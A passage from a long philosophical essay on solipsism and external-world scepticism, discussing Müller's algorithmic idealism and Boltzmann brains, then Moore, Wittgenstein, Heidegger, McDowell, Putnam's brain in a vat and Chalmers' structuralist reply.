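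Hoffman has a harder position to defend, because he claims our perceptions are probably wrong, not merely uncertain. If tables and finches are only icons, so is the evidence that led Darwin to natural selection. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract mathematics of selection, which would apply to anything that competes and reproduces. But mathematics can't show that anything behind the icons does compete and reproduce, and our only reason to think so is that finches and people appear to.

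Westerhoff concludes only that if we take these theories as a guide to what there is, we should accept the idealist principles they contain. He suggests that we need to talk about brains to state the theory, but that once we understand it, we see that brains are only part of the model. It is then unclear what has the model. If a mind has it, the theory no longer contains anything neuroscientists discovered, since Berkeley could also have said that minds form expectations about their ideas and correct them.

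The circularity is just as much a problem for a realist who hopes to use neuroscience against solipsism. Everything I know about brains has reached me through my own experience of books, lectures and pictures of scans. Citing that knowledge as proof of an external world assumes what is in question, as citing the other nine people round Russell's dinner table would. A narrow solipsist can accept predictive processing as an excellent guide to what she will experience when she reads the journals.

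A realist can still ask whether her own view explains how creatures like her could come to know the world. Predictive processing gives her a fairly good answer, because it describes how a brain with no direct access to its surroundings could learn their structure from its prediction errors. This won't persuade a solipsist, who will reply, as Sterpetti does in another context, that a fable can be coherent too. But the realist's view, unlike a fable, could have conflicted with scientific findings. If neuroscientists had found that what people see bears no relation to what is in front of them, she would have had to give up either the neuroscience or her trust in her own sight.

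## Could an objective world emerge from first-person states alone?

Neuroscience takes a world for granted, so a theory of what I will experience might do better to start with my first-person states and derive brains and everything else later. The physicist Markus Müller has tried to do this mathematically. His *Law without law* (2017) assumes no external world and no laws of physics, only a law about how one first-person state follows another. He then proves theorems about when it will seem to someone that there is an external world. He now calls this view algorithmic idealism, and he states it precisely enough for others to check its assumptions and their consequences.

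### The patient's question

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) uses a thought experiment to show why anyone might want such a theory. In 2048, a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and simulate him on a computer asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that this isn't a real question, because there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a program later, and the patient knows about both. Asking the simulated person wouldn't help, because he would say he had woken up even if the patient had died and been replaced by a copy with his memories.

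Müller thinks that the patient's question has an answer but that physics can't supply it, because physics describes the world from outside. He therefore treats "What will I experience next?" as more basic than "What is the world like?" His theory has two postulates.

1. At any moment I am a *self state*, a pattern that includes my current experiences, my memories and whatever else I contain, conscious or not. Everything there is to say about my past or future at that moment depends on this pattern.
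2. If I am in one self state now, I will be in another next. The chance of each possible successor is the probability that an ideal method of induction would give it, based on a complete description of my current state.

Induction normally means forming beliefs by expecting past regularities to continue. Müller turns it into a law of nature. The chances given by this law hold whether or not anyone calculates them, so an insect crawling along the edge of a table can have a high chance of falling without any beliefs about tables.

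Many philosophers would agree with Müller that a person is a pattern, but he rejects their view that it is the pattern of a particular brain in a particular place. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) uses the slogan "You are an unembedded pattern." On this view, the same pattern might occur in many brains or in none, and this makes no difference to what happens to me next.

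A self state need not be conscious. A person under general anaesthetic is still in one, and the theory also applies to the data on a hard disc or to a detailed description of the whole earth. Self states are abstract, like numbers, and are neither mental nor material. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated online version of his essay, Müller says that the theory is "not actually a form of idealism", despite its name.

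### Strings of bits

Müller has worked out one version in detail, which he calls the bit model. Each self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, such as 01101, and at each step it gains one more bit. The chance of the next bit is its algorithmic probability given the string so far, which comes from Solomonoff's way of weighting strings by the programs that produce them. If *x* is the string so far, the chance that the next bit is 1 is

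P(1 | *x*) = weight(*x*1) / (weight(*x*0) + weight(*x*1))

Suppose the programs whose output begins with *x*0 have a total weight of 0.0001, and those whose output begins with *x*1 have a total weight of 0.0003. The next bit then has a three in four chance of being 1. If all I have seen is a run of *n* 1s, the chance that the next bit is 0 is roughly 1/*n* for most *n*.

These figures depend on the computer that runs the programs, so Müller counts as predictions only conclusions that hold for every universal computer, meaning one that can imitate all the others. The theory therefore makes few predictions about short strings, and its predictions are mostly about what happens after a self state has accumulated a lot of information.

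One such conclusion is that regularities tend to last. If every state so far has passed some test that a computer can carry out, and passing always remains possible, the chance of failing next time eventually approaches zero. But the first thousand 1s fit both "the last bit is always 1" and "the last bit is 1 until step one million, and 0 after that", a kind of puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous. Müller replies that the second rule generally takes longer to describe, especially if the switch comes at a step with no simple description, so the first rule becomes established much sooner.

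### The theorem about worlds

A world requires more than persistent regularities. Müller's main theorem is about computable worlds. A computable world is a process that a program can simulate, possibly with chance events, together with a rule for finding my self state in it. Such a world determines the probability of each bit I might receive. Let *K* be the description length of these probabilities in bits. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2<sup>-*K*</sup>, my actual chances will converge to the ones I would have inside that world.

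The proof has three steps.

1. Solomonoff showed that if my bits really came from such a world, algorithmic probability would almost certainly approach that world's probabilities in the long run.
2. A universal computer can imitate the world if its input begins with the world's *K*-bit program, and Solomonoff's scheme gives a program of that length a weight of 2<sup>-*K*</sup>.
3. So the streams of bits for which the chances converge must have a combined algorithmic probability of at least 2<sup>-*K*</sup>.

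If this happens, I can predict my experience by pretending that I am part of a larger process that started in a simple state and followed simple laws. If a brick falls towards my foot in that process, I should expect pain. Müller thinks this is what we mean by an external world, and that its simple starting state would look to us like a Big Bang. He doesn't think a computer is actually running the process, and calls such computations "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions".

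Müller argues that simple laws can allow for chance events such as coin tosses, so what I see doesn't have to be simple even though the laws do. This is his answer to the objection that a law favouring simplicity should make life monotonous.

Suppose one world has a *K* of 100 and another has a *K* of 110. The theorem guarantees the first a probability of at least 2<sup>-100</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and the second at least 2<sup>-110</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>33</sup>. These are only minimum values, so although the first is 1,024 times as large, I am not necessarily 1,024 times as likely to find myself in the first world. The true probabilities could be much higher, because many other programs can produce the same streams. If two worlds differ only in their early history, the same stream can count towards both. The theory also doesn't predict a difference of ten bits, because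 another universal computer might reverse it.

The minimum values are also very small, and the theorem doesn't show that they add up to anything near certainty. Müller says he does not know whether the total probability of converging to *some* computable world is one, but he assumes convergence in the rest of his argument. He hopes that in a better version of the theory, in which people can forget, anyone who failed to settle into a world would eventually lose most of their memory and get another chance.

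The simplest worlds also look nothing like ours. A program that prints 1 endlessly is much shorter than one that describes oceans and people, so the theorem guarantees it a much higher probability. Müller can answer that someone who already remembers oceans isn't in a world of endless 1s. That is true, and the theory then explains well why the oceans will probably still be there tomorrow, but it explains less about why anyone came to remember oceans.

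### Would my friend see the same sunrise?

So far this is a theory about one person. Suppose I find myself in a lawful world and meet Bob, whose brain also contains a self state. The laws of my world give some chance that I will see Bob watching the sun rise tomorrow. Müller's second postulate also gives a chance that someone in Bob's self state will experience a sunrise. Realists would treat these as the same chance, but for Müller they could differ, because the second depends only on Bob's self state.

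Müller uses Solomonoff's theorem again to derive their agreement. My world and the rule for finding Bob in it are both computable, so a computable process generates Bob's history in my world. As Bob accumulates information, his own chances almost certainly approach the ones that my world gives him. Intuitively, his memories contain so much evidence about my world that an ideal reasoner could work out its laws from them and would then base its predictions on those laws. Müller calls this convergence the emergence of objective reality.

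The derivation assumes that Bob has a lot of information, never forgets any of it and survives forever. Suppose it takes 7,000 bits to describe the laws of my world and Bob's place in it, but only 50 bits to describe Bob's entire state. That is too little information to work out the laws from, so what I see happening to Bob may differ greatly from what is likely to happen to him. In such a case, Müller calls the Bob I see a "probabilistic zombie". He supports this condition with an informal argument rather than a proof.

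The name is misleading, because the Bob I see may be as conscious as anyone, and Müller now prefers "probabilistic changeling". His example in *Algorithmic Idealism* is Charlie, an intelligent being in a simulation on someone's desk. The owner puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. This doesn't alter Charlie's self state, so it can't alter the probabilities of what she experiences next, and she will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. The figure on the screen sees the rabbit and remembers Charlie's life, but she is a very unlikely successor to Charlie.

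The second postulate has an even stranger consequence for death. If a meteorite kills Bob in my world, his self state must still have a successor, so from his own point of view he doesn't die of it. Müller suspects that this result arises because the bit model can't represent forgetting, and he is working on a version that can.

The argument gives a solipsist a reason to think that someone else's point of view matches what she sees of that person. It gives her much less reason to think that this person exists in a way that an imaginary person doesn't. Müller calls his view "maximally non-solipsistic" because he holds that every possible self state exists mathematically, but that includes the self states of people who never lived.

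### Brains that form by chance

Müller's best argument for his theory is that it solves a problem in cosmology. If a universe lasts long enough, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Most Boltzmann brains would fall apart almost at once, but some cosmological models predict that they vastly outnumber the brains that evolved on planets.

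If a model in which most observers are Boltzmann brains is correct, it seems that I am probably one, since I can't tell from my memories whether I am. But then my memories of learning physics are probably false, and I have lost my reason for believing the model. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability. Some cosmologists go further and reject any such model.

This argument relies on a principle of indifference, that I should think myself equally likely to be any of the brains that match my current state. Müller denies that I am any of them. On his view, my self state occurs in all of them, as the number five occurs in the fingers of both my hands, so asking which brain I am makes as little sense as asking which hand the number five is.

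I can still ask whether my next experiences will be ordinary or chaotic. Suppose there are 10<sup>90</sup> Boltzmann brains in my current state and only one ordinary brain. Counting them would make chaos almost certain, but the second postulate makes the number of brains irrelevant. What matters is which programs contribute most to the weight of my self state, and Müller compares three ways of finding me in such a universe:

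- A fairly short program could simulate the universe and follow one person on a planet.
- Another fairly short program could search the universe for any brain at all and follow that one. But the chance that this brain would have my memories is minute.
- A third could search specifically for a brain with my memories. It would find one, but it would have to contain a complete description of me, so it would be very long.

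The program that follows the person on the planet therefore dominates, and I should expect an ordinary afternoon.

The solution works if the second postulate is true. A realist who rejects the postulate can still doubt the principle of indifference, which isn't part of physics either. But then she needs another account of what to expect, and Müller is right that physics alone doesn't give her one.

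### McQueen's dilemma

In July 2026, Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who is a realist, published an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree. Such projects usually end in an experiment, but no experiment could easily settle this dispute. So they agreed to count theirs as a success if it produced an important new insight, either because McQueen accepted a new answer or because Müller admitted that his theory needed more work.

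McQueen's first objection is that the second postulate gives the chance that "you" will be in a certain state next without explaining what "you" are. He uses two theories of the self that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. In one, a self is something fundamental that moves from state to state, like a soul. In the other, "self" is only a convenient name for a series of connected states.

If selves are fundamental, there must be a definite number of them, but Müller's solution to the Boltzmann brain problem relies on there being nothing to count. My sister's self could also make an improbable jump into a disintegrating Boltzmann brain while I was talking to her, and McQueen asks who would then be left in the room with me. If surgeons divided someone's brain and put the halves in two bodies, the self would jump into one body and leave the other empty, and nobody could tell which.

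If selves are only series of states, something has to connect the states. Parfit could appeal to continuity in space and time, but Müller's self states aren't in space or time. Psychological similarity isn't enough either, because it doesn't single out one successor. My next state could be one in which I read the next sentence, reread this one or throw the page away. McQueen considers joining each state to its most probable successor, but then nothing improbable could happen to anyone. The patient with the divided brain would also have two equally probable successors.

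Müller replies that his theory contains self states but no selves, and that he takes "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question, without defining it in other terms. If someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates both resulting people, and so on for *n* rounds, 2<sup>*n*</sup> people will remember being Alice. All of them may be conscious, and no fact about the world settles which one she became. But before the experiment, Alice can still ask what she should expect, and the theory assigns probabilities to what she might experience. Müller compares these with the probabilities in quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

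Physicists can repeat a measurement a thousand times and compare the results with the predicted probabilities, but nobody can do this for Alice, because every possible outcome happens to someone. This difference weakens the comparison with physics. It is also unclear what the chances add. If one successor has a 90% chance and another has 10%, both exist, both may be conscious, and both remember being Alice. Müller wants to say that Alice should expect to be the first, but McQueen asked him to explain that very claim.

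### What a Boltzmann brain might know

McQueen's second objection uses Müller's example of the insect. The insect is likely to fall because its self state contains traces of the table's edge, even if it isn't aware of them. A Boltzmann brain's self state might likewise contain unnoticed traces of the chaos around it, perhaps in the outer layers of the brain. An ideal reasoner could then predict that the brain was about to disintegrate, and the chance of this would be high. Müller could define self states to exclude such traces, but McQueen thinks this would be an arbitrary way to get the answer Müller wants.

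Müller argues that almost all Boltzmann brains have practically no correlation with their environment, in either their conscious or their unconscious parts, because they form by chance in chaotic surroundings. The self state of such a brain therefore doesn't help predict what it will see next, and the shortest description of its next experiences is a list of them. An ordinary brain has spent years interacting with its surroundings, so its state is very useful for predicting what comes next.

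This can't be the whole answer. If I toss a coin a hundred times, every particular sequence of results has a tiny chance, but one of them will occur. Likewise, each chaotic future may be very improbable while chaos in general is not. McQueen and Müller say that the exact argument instead depends on whether a short program exists for which both my past and my future are typical. A program for an ordinary life followed by chaos has to specify when the chaos begins, like the rule that switches from 1s to 0s at step one million. This makes it longer than a program for an ordinary life that simply continues, which is a better reason to expect my life to stay ordinary.

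Müller conceded that he needs to explain more clearly what the chances mean, particularly because people generally can't check them by repeating an experiment. He also conceded that he had said too little about how people should form expectations when they have access to only part of their self state. McQueen conceded less. He signed the joint conclusion that neither objection requires Müller to change his postulates, and that counting Boltzmann brains is not enough to show that I am one. But he didn't accept the theory, and the two leave readers to judge whether it survives.

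### Where does the order come from?

McQueen's insect also helps explain prediction error. On Müller's theory, my chances depend on my whole self state, but I form my expectations from the part I am conscious of. I am surprised when unnoticed information in the rest of my state makes a difference. Someone who expects a dry rock and sees water may have had enough memories of the moon and other beaches to predict the tide, without having put them together. Learning brings her expectations closer to the chances. Some surprises will remain, because even a complete description of her state would usually give only probabilities.

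So Müller can accept the conclusion of the argument from prediction error. On his view, what exists beyond my consciousness is the unconscious part of my self state and the law that acts on it, so he doesn't need a sea to exist as well. But if nothing in my self state indicates whether the rock was under water at three this morning, then nothing else determines it either. There are only the chances of what I will find, which brings him close to phenomenalism.

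The order in my experience comes from the second postulate, a law that favours simple continuations. If Müller had instead chosen a law on which each new bit was 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever came before, my experience would be a patternless stream and no lasting world would emerge. Müller openly describes his approach as assuming that universal induction works everywhere.

Müller's postulate does explain more than it assumes. It doesn't mention space, matter, other people or any particular law of physics, yet it implies that many separate regularities can be consequences of a single simple process, and that my friend and I should usually agree about that process. These results require only one law, and they improve on lawful solipsism, which gave no reason to expect world-like laws.

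Müller defends that law as the natural one because it relies only on what computers can and can't do, which is a matter of mathematics. That makes it less arbitrary than a law designed to produce tides, but it doesn't explain why the chance of an experience should depend on how easily a computer could describe it. Müller takes it as a basic fact that experience continues in simple ways, just as a realist takes it as a basic fact that the world has simple laws. His assumption is more economical but about equally mysterious.

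Observation is unlikely to decide between them. Müller's theorems imply that his predictions agree in the long run with those of ordinary physics, so a successful everyday forecast supports both views equally. The theory could still fail, for example if a better version of it predicted wild changes in the laws of nature. But it differs from realism mostly in cases that nobody could report back on, such as being copied into a simulation or dying.

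## Is it a mistake to start from consciousness?

Müller, like Descartes, begins with one person's states and tries to reason from them to a world. Some philosophers think nobody needs to do this, because I know about hands and rocks at least as well as I know about my experience of them. Others think that the sceptic's question makes no sense, or that most of my beliefs would be true even if a demon produced my experience. If any of them is right, I may be justified in believing that the sea exists without first arguing for it from my mistaken predictions about the tide.

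### Moore's hands

G. E. Moore gave the shortest argument of this kind. In *Proof of an External World* (1939), a lecture to the British Academy, he held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then held up the other and added "and here is another". He concluded that at least two external things existed. By "external" he meant something that could exist while nobody was experiencing it, so a headache wouldn't count.

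Moore thought this was a perfectly rigorous proof because its premises differed from its conclusion, he knew them to be true, and the conclusion followed from them. He compared it to settling a dispute about whether a page contains three misprints by pointing to each one.

Moore admitted that he couldn't prove his premises. To prove that here was a hand, he would have had to prove that he wasn't dreaming. He thought he had conclusive evidence that he was awake, but he couldn't say what all of it was. He denied that he needed to prove the premises, because "I can know things, which I cannot prove", and this is his best point. A sceptic also relies on premises she hasn't proved, such as her principle about when evidence justifies a belief, and Moore was more certain of his hands than of any principle like that. His greater certainty is a good reason to suspect a mistake in her argument, though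 it doesn't show what the mistake is.

Most readers have thought that Moore's proof begs the question, because nobody who doubts the existence of an external world will grant that he is holding up a hand. Moore never answered this objection in print. Doulas, in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, reports from unpublished lecture notes that Moore had been struggling with the problem only months before the proof. In them, he says that an argument begs the question in the "important" sense if you can't know its premise without already knowing its conclusion. For example, you can't use "God inspired the Bible" to prove that God exists.

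But Moore then thought of a similar argument that seems perfectly good. The logician J. N. Keynes wrote the preface to one of his books in 1884, so he was alive in 1884. Moore thought that nobody could know this premise without knowing the conclusion either, and he couldn't explain why only the argument about God begs the question ("This question is what I can't answer"). When he gave his proof, he left this condition out.

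Doulas also argues that Moore was attacking idealists, who can grant that he knew he had hands. Even so, the proof would not have troubled Berkeley. He believed he had hands but denied that they could exist unperceived, so he would have rejected the step from hands to external things.

The philosopher James Pryor defends Moore against the charge of circularity. He thinks an experience of seeing a hand justifies me in believing there is one, as long as I have no particular reason for doubt. On his view, I don't first need a reason to believe in an external world. He thinks Moore's proof is sound but won't persuade anyone who already doubts its conclusion.

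If Moore can infer from his hand that there is an external world, he should also be able to infer that no demon is faking the hand. Vogel objects to this sort of inference with the example of a burglar alarm that sends a message to my phone. A burglar would set it off, but so would a short circuit. Suppose a burglar does set it off, and the message is enough for me to know that there has been a break-in. I could then deduce that the message wasn't due to a short circuit with no break-in. But the alarm sends the same message in both cases, and programming my phone to make the deduction and display the result wouldn't make the system any better at distinguishing them. Vogel doesn't see why the deduction should work any better in my head. This seems right, and it counts against using Moore's hands to rule out a demon, even if Moore does know that he has hands.

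### A diary with one reader

A solipsist needs words to describe her experience. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that she couldn't give those words a meaning by herself. He means a language that refers to sensations only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* points out that a diary in secret code doesn't count, because someone might decipher it.

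1000-Word Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein’s Private Language Argument* (2014) puts Wittgenstein's diarist on a desert island. Whenever he has a certain sensation, he concentrates on it and writes "S". A week later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. He may feel sure it is the same sensation, but he has nothing to check this feeling against. In a passage quoted in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so we can't talk about "right" here. "S" has no meaning if no use of it could be wrong.

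If this argument works, Descartes could not have started from his own consciousness alone, as he thought he did. Even "I seem to feel warm" would have meaning only because there are standards for using "warm" that don't depend on how things seem to me.

Some critics reply that my memory can also mislead me about ordinary words like "table". Wittgenstein's defenders answer that the diarist's problem is that nothing settles what would count as remembering correctly, not that his memory is bad. He can't solve this by consulting a second memory, which Wittgenstein compares to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports are true.

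A better reply for the solipsist is that sensations come in patterns. Wittgenstein imagines someone who finds that whenever he has a particular sensation, an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. A solipsist could write "S" when she seems to have the sensation, predict that she will seem to see the instrument's needle go up, and decide that she had misidentified the sensation if she doesn't. She could then distinguish seeming right from being right, relying only on the regularity of her experience. Wittgenstein could ask what gives her word "needle" its meaning, and she has no complete answer. But she can say that she already speaks a language she seems to have learned from other people. As with Kant's proof, it isn't clear why she needs real teachers and not just the experience of having had them.

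### Doubts need hinges

In notes published as *On Certainty* (1969), Wittgenstein agreed that Moore couldn't sensibly doubt that he had hands, but thought it was a mistake to say that he *knew* it. When I claim to know something, you can ask how I know, and Moore could offer nothing more certain than the hands themselves. If a blind man asked me whether I had two hands, I wouldn't look down to make sure, because if I doubted that I had hands, I would have no reason to trust my eyes.

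Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. I can check whether a banknote is genuine only if I don't also doubt that there are banknotes, that I can see, and that I know what "genuine" means. Someone who tried to doubt everything would have to doubt the meaning of her words, and so couldn't express a doubt.

This is a good account of how checking works, but a belief that we hold fixed while checking others can still be false. One of Wittgenstein's examples of something we all believe was that nobody can get to the moon, and astronauts landed there in the year his notes appeared. The belief that physical objects exist is much more basic, and no expedition could refute it. But Wittgenstein called our most basic beliefs groundless, so he wasn't offering a reason to think that they are true. A lawful solipsist also has hinges. She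 relies on her memory, the meanings of her words and the patterns in her experience, and she can question whether the sea exists without questioning any of these.

### Heidegger's carpenter

Kant called it a scandal that nobody had proved the existence of things outside us. In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger replied that the real scandal is that "such proofs are expected and attempted again and again".

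Heidegger thought these proofs start from an invented person. A carpenter at work reaches for the hammer to drive in a nail, which will hold up a board, which will be part of a house for someone to live in. She doesn't infer that there is a hammer from a brown patch and a hard feeling. Heidegger thought that to be a person is to be involved with things in this way, and he called it being-in-the-world. We can stop work and stare at the hammer until it is only a brown shape, but we then have less than we started with. Philosophers who ask how the mind gets from the shape to the hammer have forgotten that they started with the hammer and got the shape by ignoring what it is for.

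Heidegger may well be right about how we live, but if the carpenter had been dreaming all her life, she would have reached for the hammer in the same way, to build a house for someone who didn't exist. If "world" only means the network of purposes in which she uses the hammer, the lifelong dreamer has a world too, and it may depend entirely on her mind. According to an article on brains in vats in the journal *Meta*, Heidegger means a real world, not a private one, so we can't be brains in vats. On that reading he contradicts the sceptic, but he then needs a reason to think that the dreamer is impossible, and the description of the carpenter doesn't provide one.

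### Seeing the rock itself

The underdetermination argument assumes that I could have exactly the same experience whether I was seeing a rock or being deceived by a demon. John McDowell denies this. He thinks that when I see a rock, the rock itself is present to me, so I couldn't have that experience without it. If I hallucinate a rock, I have a different kind of experience, though I can't tell it apart from seeing one. On his view, then, when I see the rock I have better evidence than the demon's victim. My evidence is that I *see* that there is a rock, which can't be true unless there is one.

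The obvious objection is that I don't know which kind of experience I am having. McDowell's supporters can answer that although a dreamer often believes he is awake, it doesn't follow that someone who is awake can't know that he is.

Vogel accepts for the sake of argument that seeing puts me in direct contact with the rock. He objects that this contact doesn't yet give me knowledge, because I might still be unable to tell seeing the rock from a state that involves no rock. McDowell needs to explain why the contact matters to what I know, and not only to what seeing is. McDowell's view describes how I could know about the rock if I am seeing it, but it doesn't help me work out whether I am seeing it.

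Reynolds argues in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses* that the sceptic confuses two kinds of justification. Suppose I see Sarah giving a talk at a conference. I recognise Sarah, but I infer that the organisers chose her paper in the usual way. Someone can challenge the inference by offering another explanation, such as a special invitation. To challenge my belief that it is Sarah, they would normally ask whether I know what she looks like and got a good look at her. The sceptic suggests that a demon causes my experience, and so treats everything I see as if I had inferred it to explain that experience.

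This would explain why the demon hypothesis troubles us even though it explains so little, and why we stop worrying about it as soon as we think about something else. But Reynolds says he is addressing people who already trust common sense, and isn't trying to persuade the sceptic. He also allows that a brain in a vat could "recognise" Sarah, in his sense of the word, by processing the same input in the same way. So recognising Sarah in this sense can't establish that she is there.

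### Knowing without being able to show it

A small child who hears rain on the roof knows that it is raining, though she has never wondered whether her hearing is reliable. Reliabilists conclude that knowledge doesn't require the ability to defend a belief. On a simple version of their view, I know something if my belief is true and a reliable process produced it. I don't have to rule out the demon, as long as there isn't one and my senses work. This is an attractive account of what children and animals know, and it means that I can know things about the world without first justifying my belief in it from my own conscious experience.

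Peter Carruthers accepts this account of knowledge, but argues in *The Problem of the External World*, a chapter of his *Human Knowledge and Human Nature*, that it is "of little help" against scepticism. If there is a physical world and my senses are reliable, I know about the world. The sceptic wants to know whether I *know that I know*, which depends on whether those conditions hold. Suppose a patient asks whether her blood test is accurate. The doctor doesn't answer her question by saying that if it is, she is healthy, even if that is true.

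Reliabilism is even less help to someone who has suspended belief in the world. Knowledge requires belief, so if she no longer believes there is a rock in front of her, she doesn't know there is one, however good her eyes are. She needs a reason to start believing again. Knowing that her eyes are reliable would give her one, but she has suspended belief in her eyes as well. A reliabilist can tell her only that she would have knowledge if she went back to her old beliefs and they were true and reliably formed.

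Carruthers also thinks that we are probably born with a tendency to see objects in space, so our most basic beliefs are about objects, not sensations. This removes one traditional reason for starting from sensations. But he points out that these innate beliefs could still be false, so our whole system of beliefs might be "built upon sand". He uses inference to the best explanation to argue that it isn't.

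### Putnam's vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that if I had always been a brain in a vat, I couldn't think that I was one. An ant that happens to trace a line in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill hasn't drawn him, because it has never had any contact with him. In the same way, Putnam thought, a brain that has never had any contact with trees can't think about trees, whatever images pass through it. Its word "tree" refers to nothing, or perhaps to the part of the computer program that gives it experiences of trees.

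I can think about trees, so it seems to follow that I am not such a brain. But this argument assumes that trees exist. *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Briesen 2008) presents a version by the philosopher Olaf Müller that avoids this assumption.

1. Either brains exist or they don't.
2. If they don't, I am not a brain in a vat.
3. If they do, my word "brain" refers to brains.
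4. The word "brain", as a lifelong brain in a vat uses it, does not refer to brains.
5. So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

A brain in a vat could go through the same steps, but Briesen argues that its conclusion would still be true. Its words would have different meanings, so it would be concluding that it isn't a simulated brain in a simulated vat. Many critics have also objected that if Putnam were right, I couldn't know what my own words mean, since I don't know what caused me to use them. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that this doesn't follow.

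Putnam's argument fails if the sceptic changes her story slightly. Suppose aliens put my brain in a vat five minutes ago and then destroyed the earth. I had a lifetime of contact with trees and brains, so my words still refer to them, and my belief that there is a tree outside my window is false. The new story casts doubt on fewer of my beliefs, since those about earlier events, such as a keeper stroking a tiger at the Berlin zoo last week, may still be true. But I can't use my memories to prove that such an operation is impossible, because the aliens might have tampered with them.

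Briesen tries to rule out the recent vat because of its complexity. It needs an ordinary world to explain my earlier life, plus aliens and a computer to explain the last five minutes. If the ordinary explanation has a 90% chance of being right, and the aliens have a one in a thousand chance given that explanation, the combined story has a chance of only 0.09%. But the ordinary view also adds a claim, that *nobody* has put my brain in a vat. The comparison therefore depends on how likely the aliens are, which we can't settle just by pointing out that they are an addition. I think they are very unlikely, but for ordinary reasons that a sceptic will question.

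Even if Putnam's argument succeeded, it wouldn't establish that there is a world. Its second step allows that there may be no brains, and a narrow solipsist can accept the conclusion because she has never believed in vats.

### Would a deceiver's world be good enough?

Deceiver hypotheses seem threatening because they seem to make nearly all my beliefs false. In 1949, O. K. Bouwsma questioned whether they would. If a demon replaced all my flowers with paper ones, I could discover the trick by touching and smelling them. If the demon made flowers that passed every test anyone could perform, Bouwsma thought it would be wrong to call them an illusion. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, replies that we can easily make sense of an illusion nobody could discover. But he agrees, for a different reason, that most of the victim's beliefs would be true.

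He doesn't think Putnam's theory of meaning is enough. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off. Real chemical processes caused them to use the word, but it refers to nothing. The word "tree" might also refer to nothing when a brain in a vat uses it, even though part of a computer program causes the brain to use it.

Chalmers relies instead on structure. On his view, "mass" means whatever property does a certain job, which includes making things harder to push. If *T*(mass) is everything our theory says about mass, we can replace the word with a variable:

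∃*φ* *T*(*φ*)

This means that some property *φ* does everything that mass does in the theory. We can replace "charge", "distance" and other physical terms in the same way. If we kept only the logical and mathematical terms, almost any collection with enough things in it would fit the resulting description. Chalmers therefore requires *φ* to be a reasonably natural property, with the right causal connections to other properties and to experience.

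A complete simulation of our world would meet these requirements. Its computer would contain a data structure for each object. The values in these structures would affect one another as masses and distances do, and would give me the same experiences. So if I live in such a simulation, there really are tables and I really have hands, though they consist of bits. Chalmers says the same about a demon who keeps track of a whole world in his mind. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he accepts that we can't know we are not in a simulation, but denies that this prevents us from knowing that we have hands.

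The main question is whether structure is all we mean by words like "table" and "distance". Vogel thinks that real distance involves more than a pattern of causes, and Hanley (2016) uses the ordinary meaning of words for kinds of things to argue that Chalmers's view does not solve the problem of scepticism. I think Chalmers's case is stronger for "mass", which few people could define except by what it does, than for "hand".

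His view also leaves out other people's minds, as he admits. In *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, Helton (2023) imagines that the brain's world contains trains and molecules but no other minds. Helton argues that reproducing the structure of people's observable behaviour would not guarantee minds, even if, as functionalists think, a mind is whatever plays a certain role. The role of fear, for example, includes its connections with other mental states, and a simulation could reproduce everything that observers see a frightened person do without reproducing those connections. The lonely brain could then know that there are pieces of paper in a ballot box, but not that anyone voted. It would lose much of what it believes about politics, religion, art and history.

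Chalmers's argument doesn't affect narrow solipsism. It works for scenarios in which a demon or computer produces our experience, because the demon or computer contains a detailed model of a world, and parts of that model can play the roles of masses and tables. A narrow solipsist believes in no such model. Even if her stream of experience obeys laws, nothing in it plays the role of the sea while she is in a dreamless sleep. If she is right, there are no tides when nobody is looking, and most of our beliefs about the coast are false. To answer her, I need a reason to think that something lies behind my experience, and a theory of what "sea" means can't provide one.

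### Does scepticism need Descartes?

Many philosophers think that scepticism depends on an outdated picture of the mind, in which I perceive only my own sensations and have to infer everything else. Vogel replies that a sceptic doesn't need this picture. The sceptic can even grant that there are no sensations, and that seeing a rock just causes me to believe that a rock is there.

1. If two situations would affect my sense organs in the same way, I can't know by perception which of them I am in.
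2. An ordinary world and a well-programmed vat would affect them in the same way.
3. So I can't know by perception that I am in an ordinary world.
4. I have no other way of knowing it, so I know nothing about the world around me.

The first step is plausible because it applies to any detector. Suppose a thermometer is accurate up to 100 degrees, but shows something between 80 and 90 whenever the temperature is above 100. If it reads 87, I can't tell from the reading whether the temperature is 87 or over 100.

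Whether perception puts us in direct contact with things makes no difference to the sceptic's argument. Vogel imagines two ways for a man called Charlie to watch a live opera. Charlie can look at a television, or he can plug the cable into a socket in his head, so that the signal goes straight to the visual part of his brain. With the cable in his head, he no longer has to infer what is happening on stage from what he sees on a screen. But he still can't tell apart any two performances that he couldn't tell apart on the television.

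Critics will say that the first step is too strict, because I don't have to consider every remote possibility before I can trust my eyes. Vogel therefore gives the sceptic a weaker principle, that I know something by perception only if I wouldn't have believed it had it been false. I can still know by perception that there is a rabbit in my garden, because if there weren't, I wouldn't believe there was. But I can't know by perception that I am not a brain in a vat, because if I were one, I would still believe that I wasn't. The burglar alarm example suggests that I can't know this by deducing it from the fact that there is a rabbit either.

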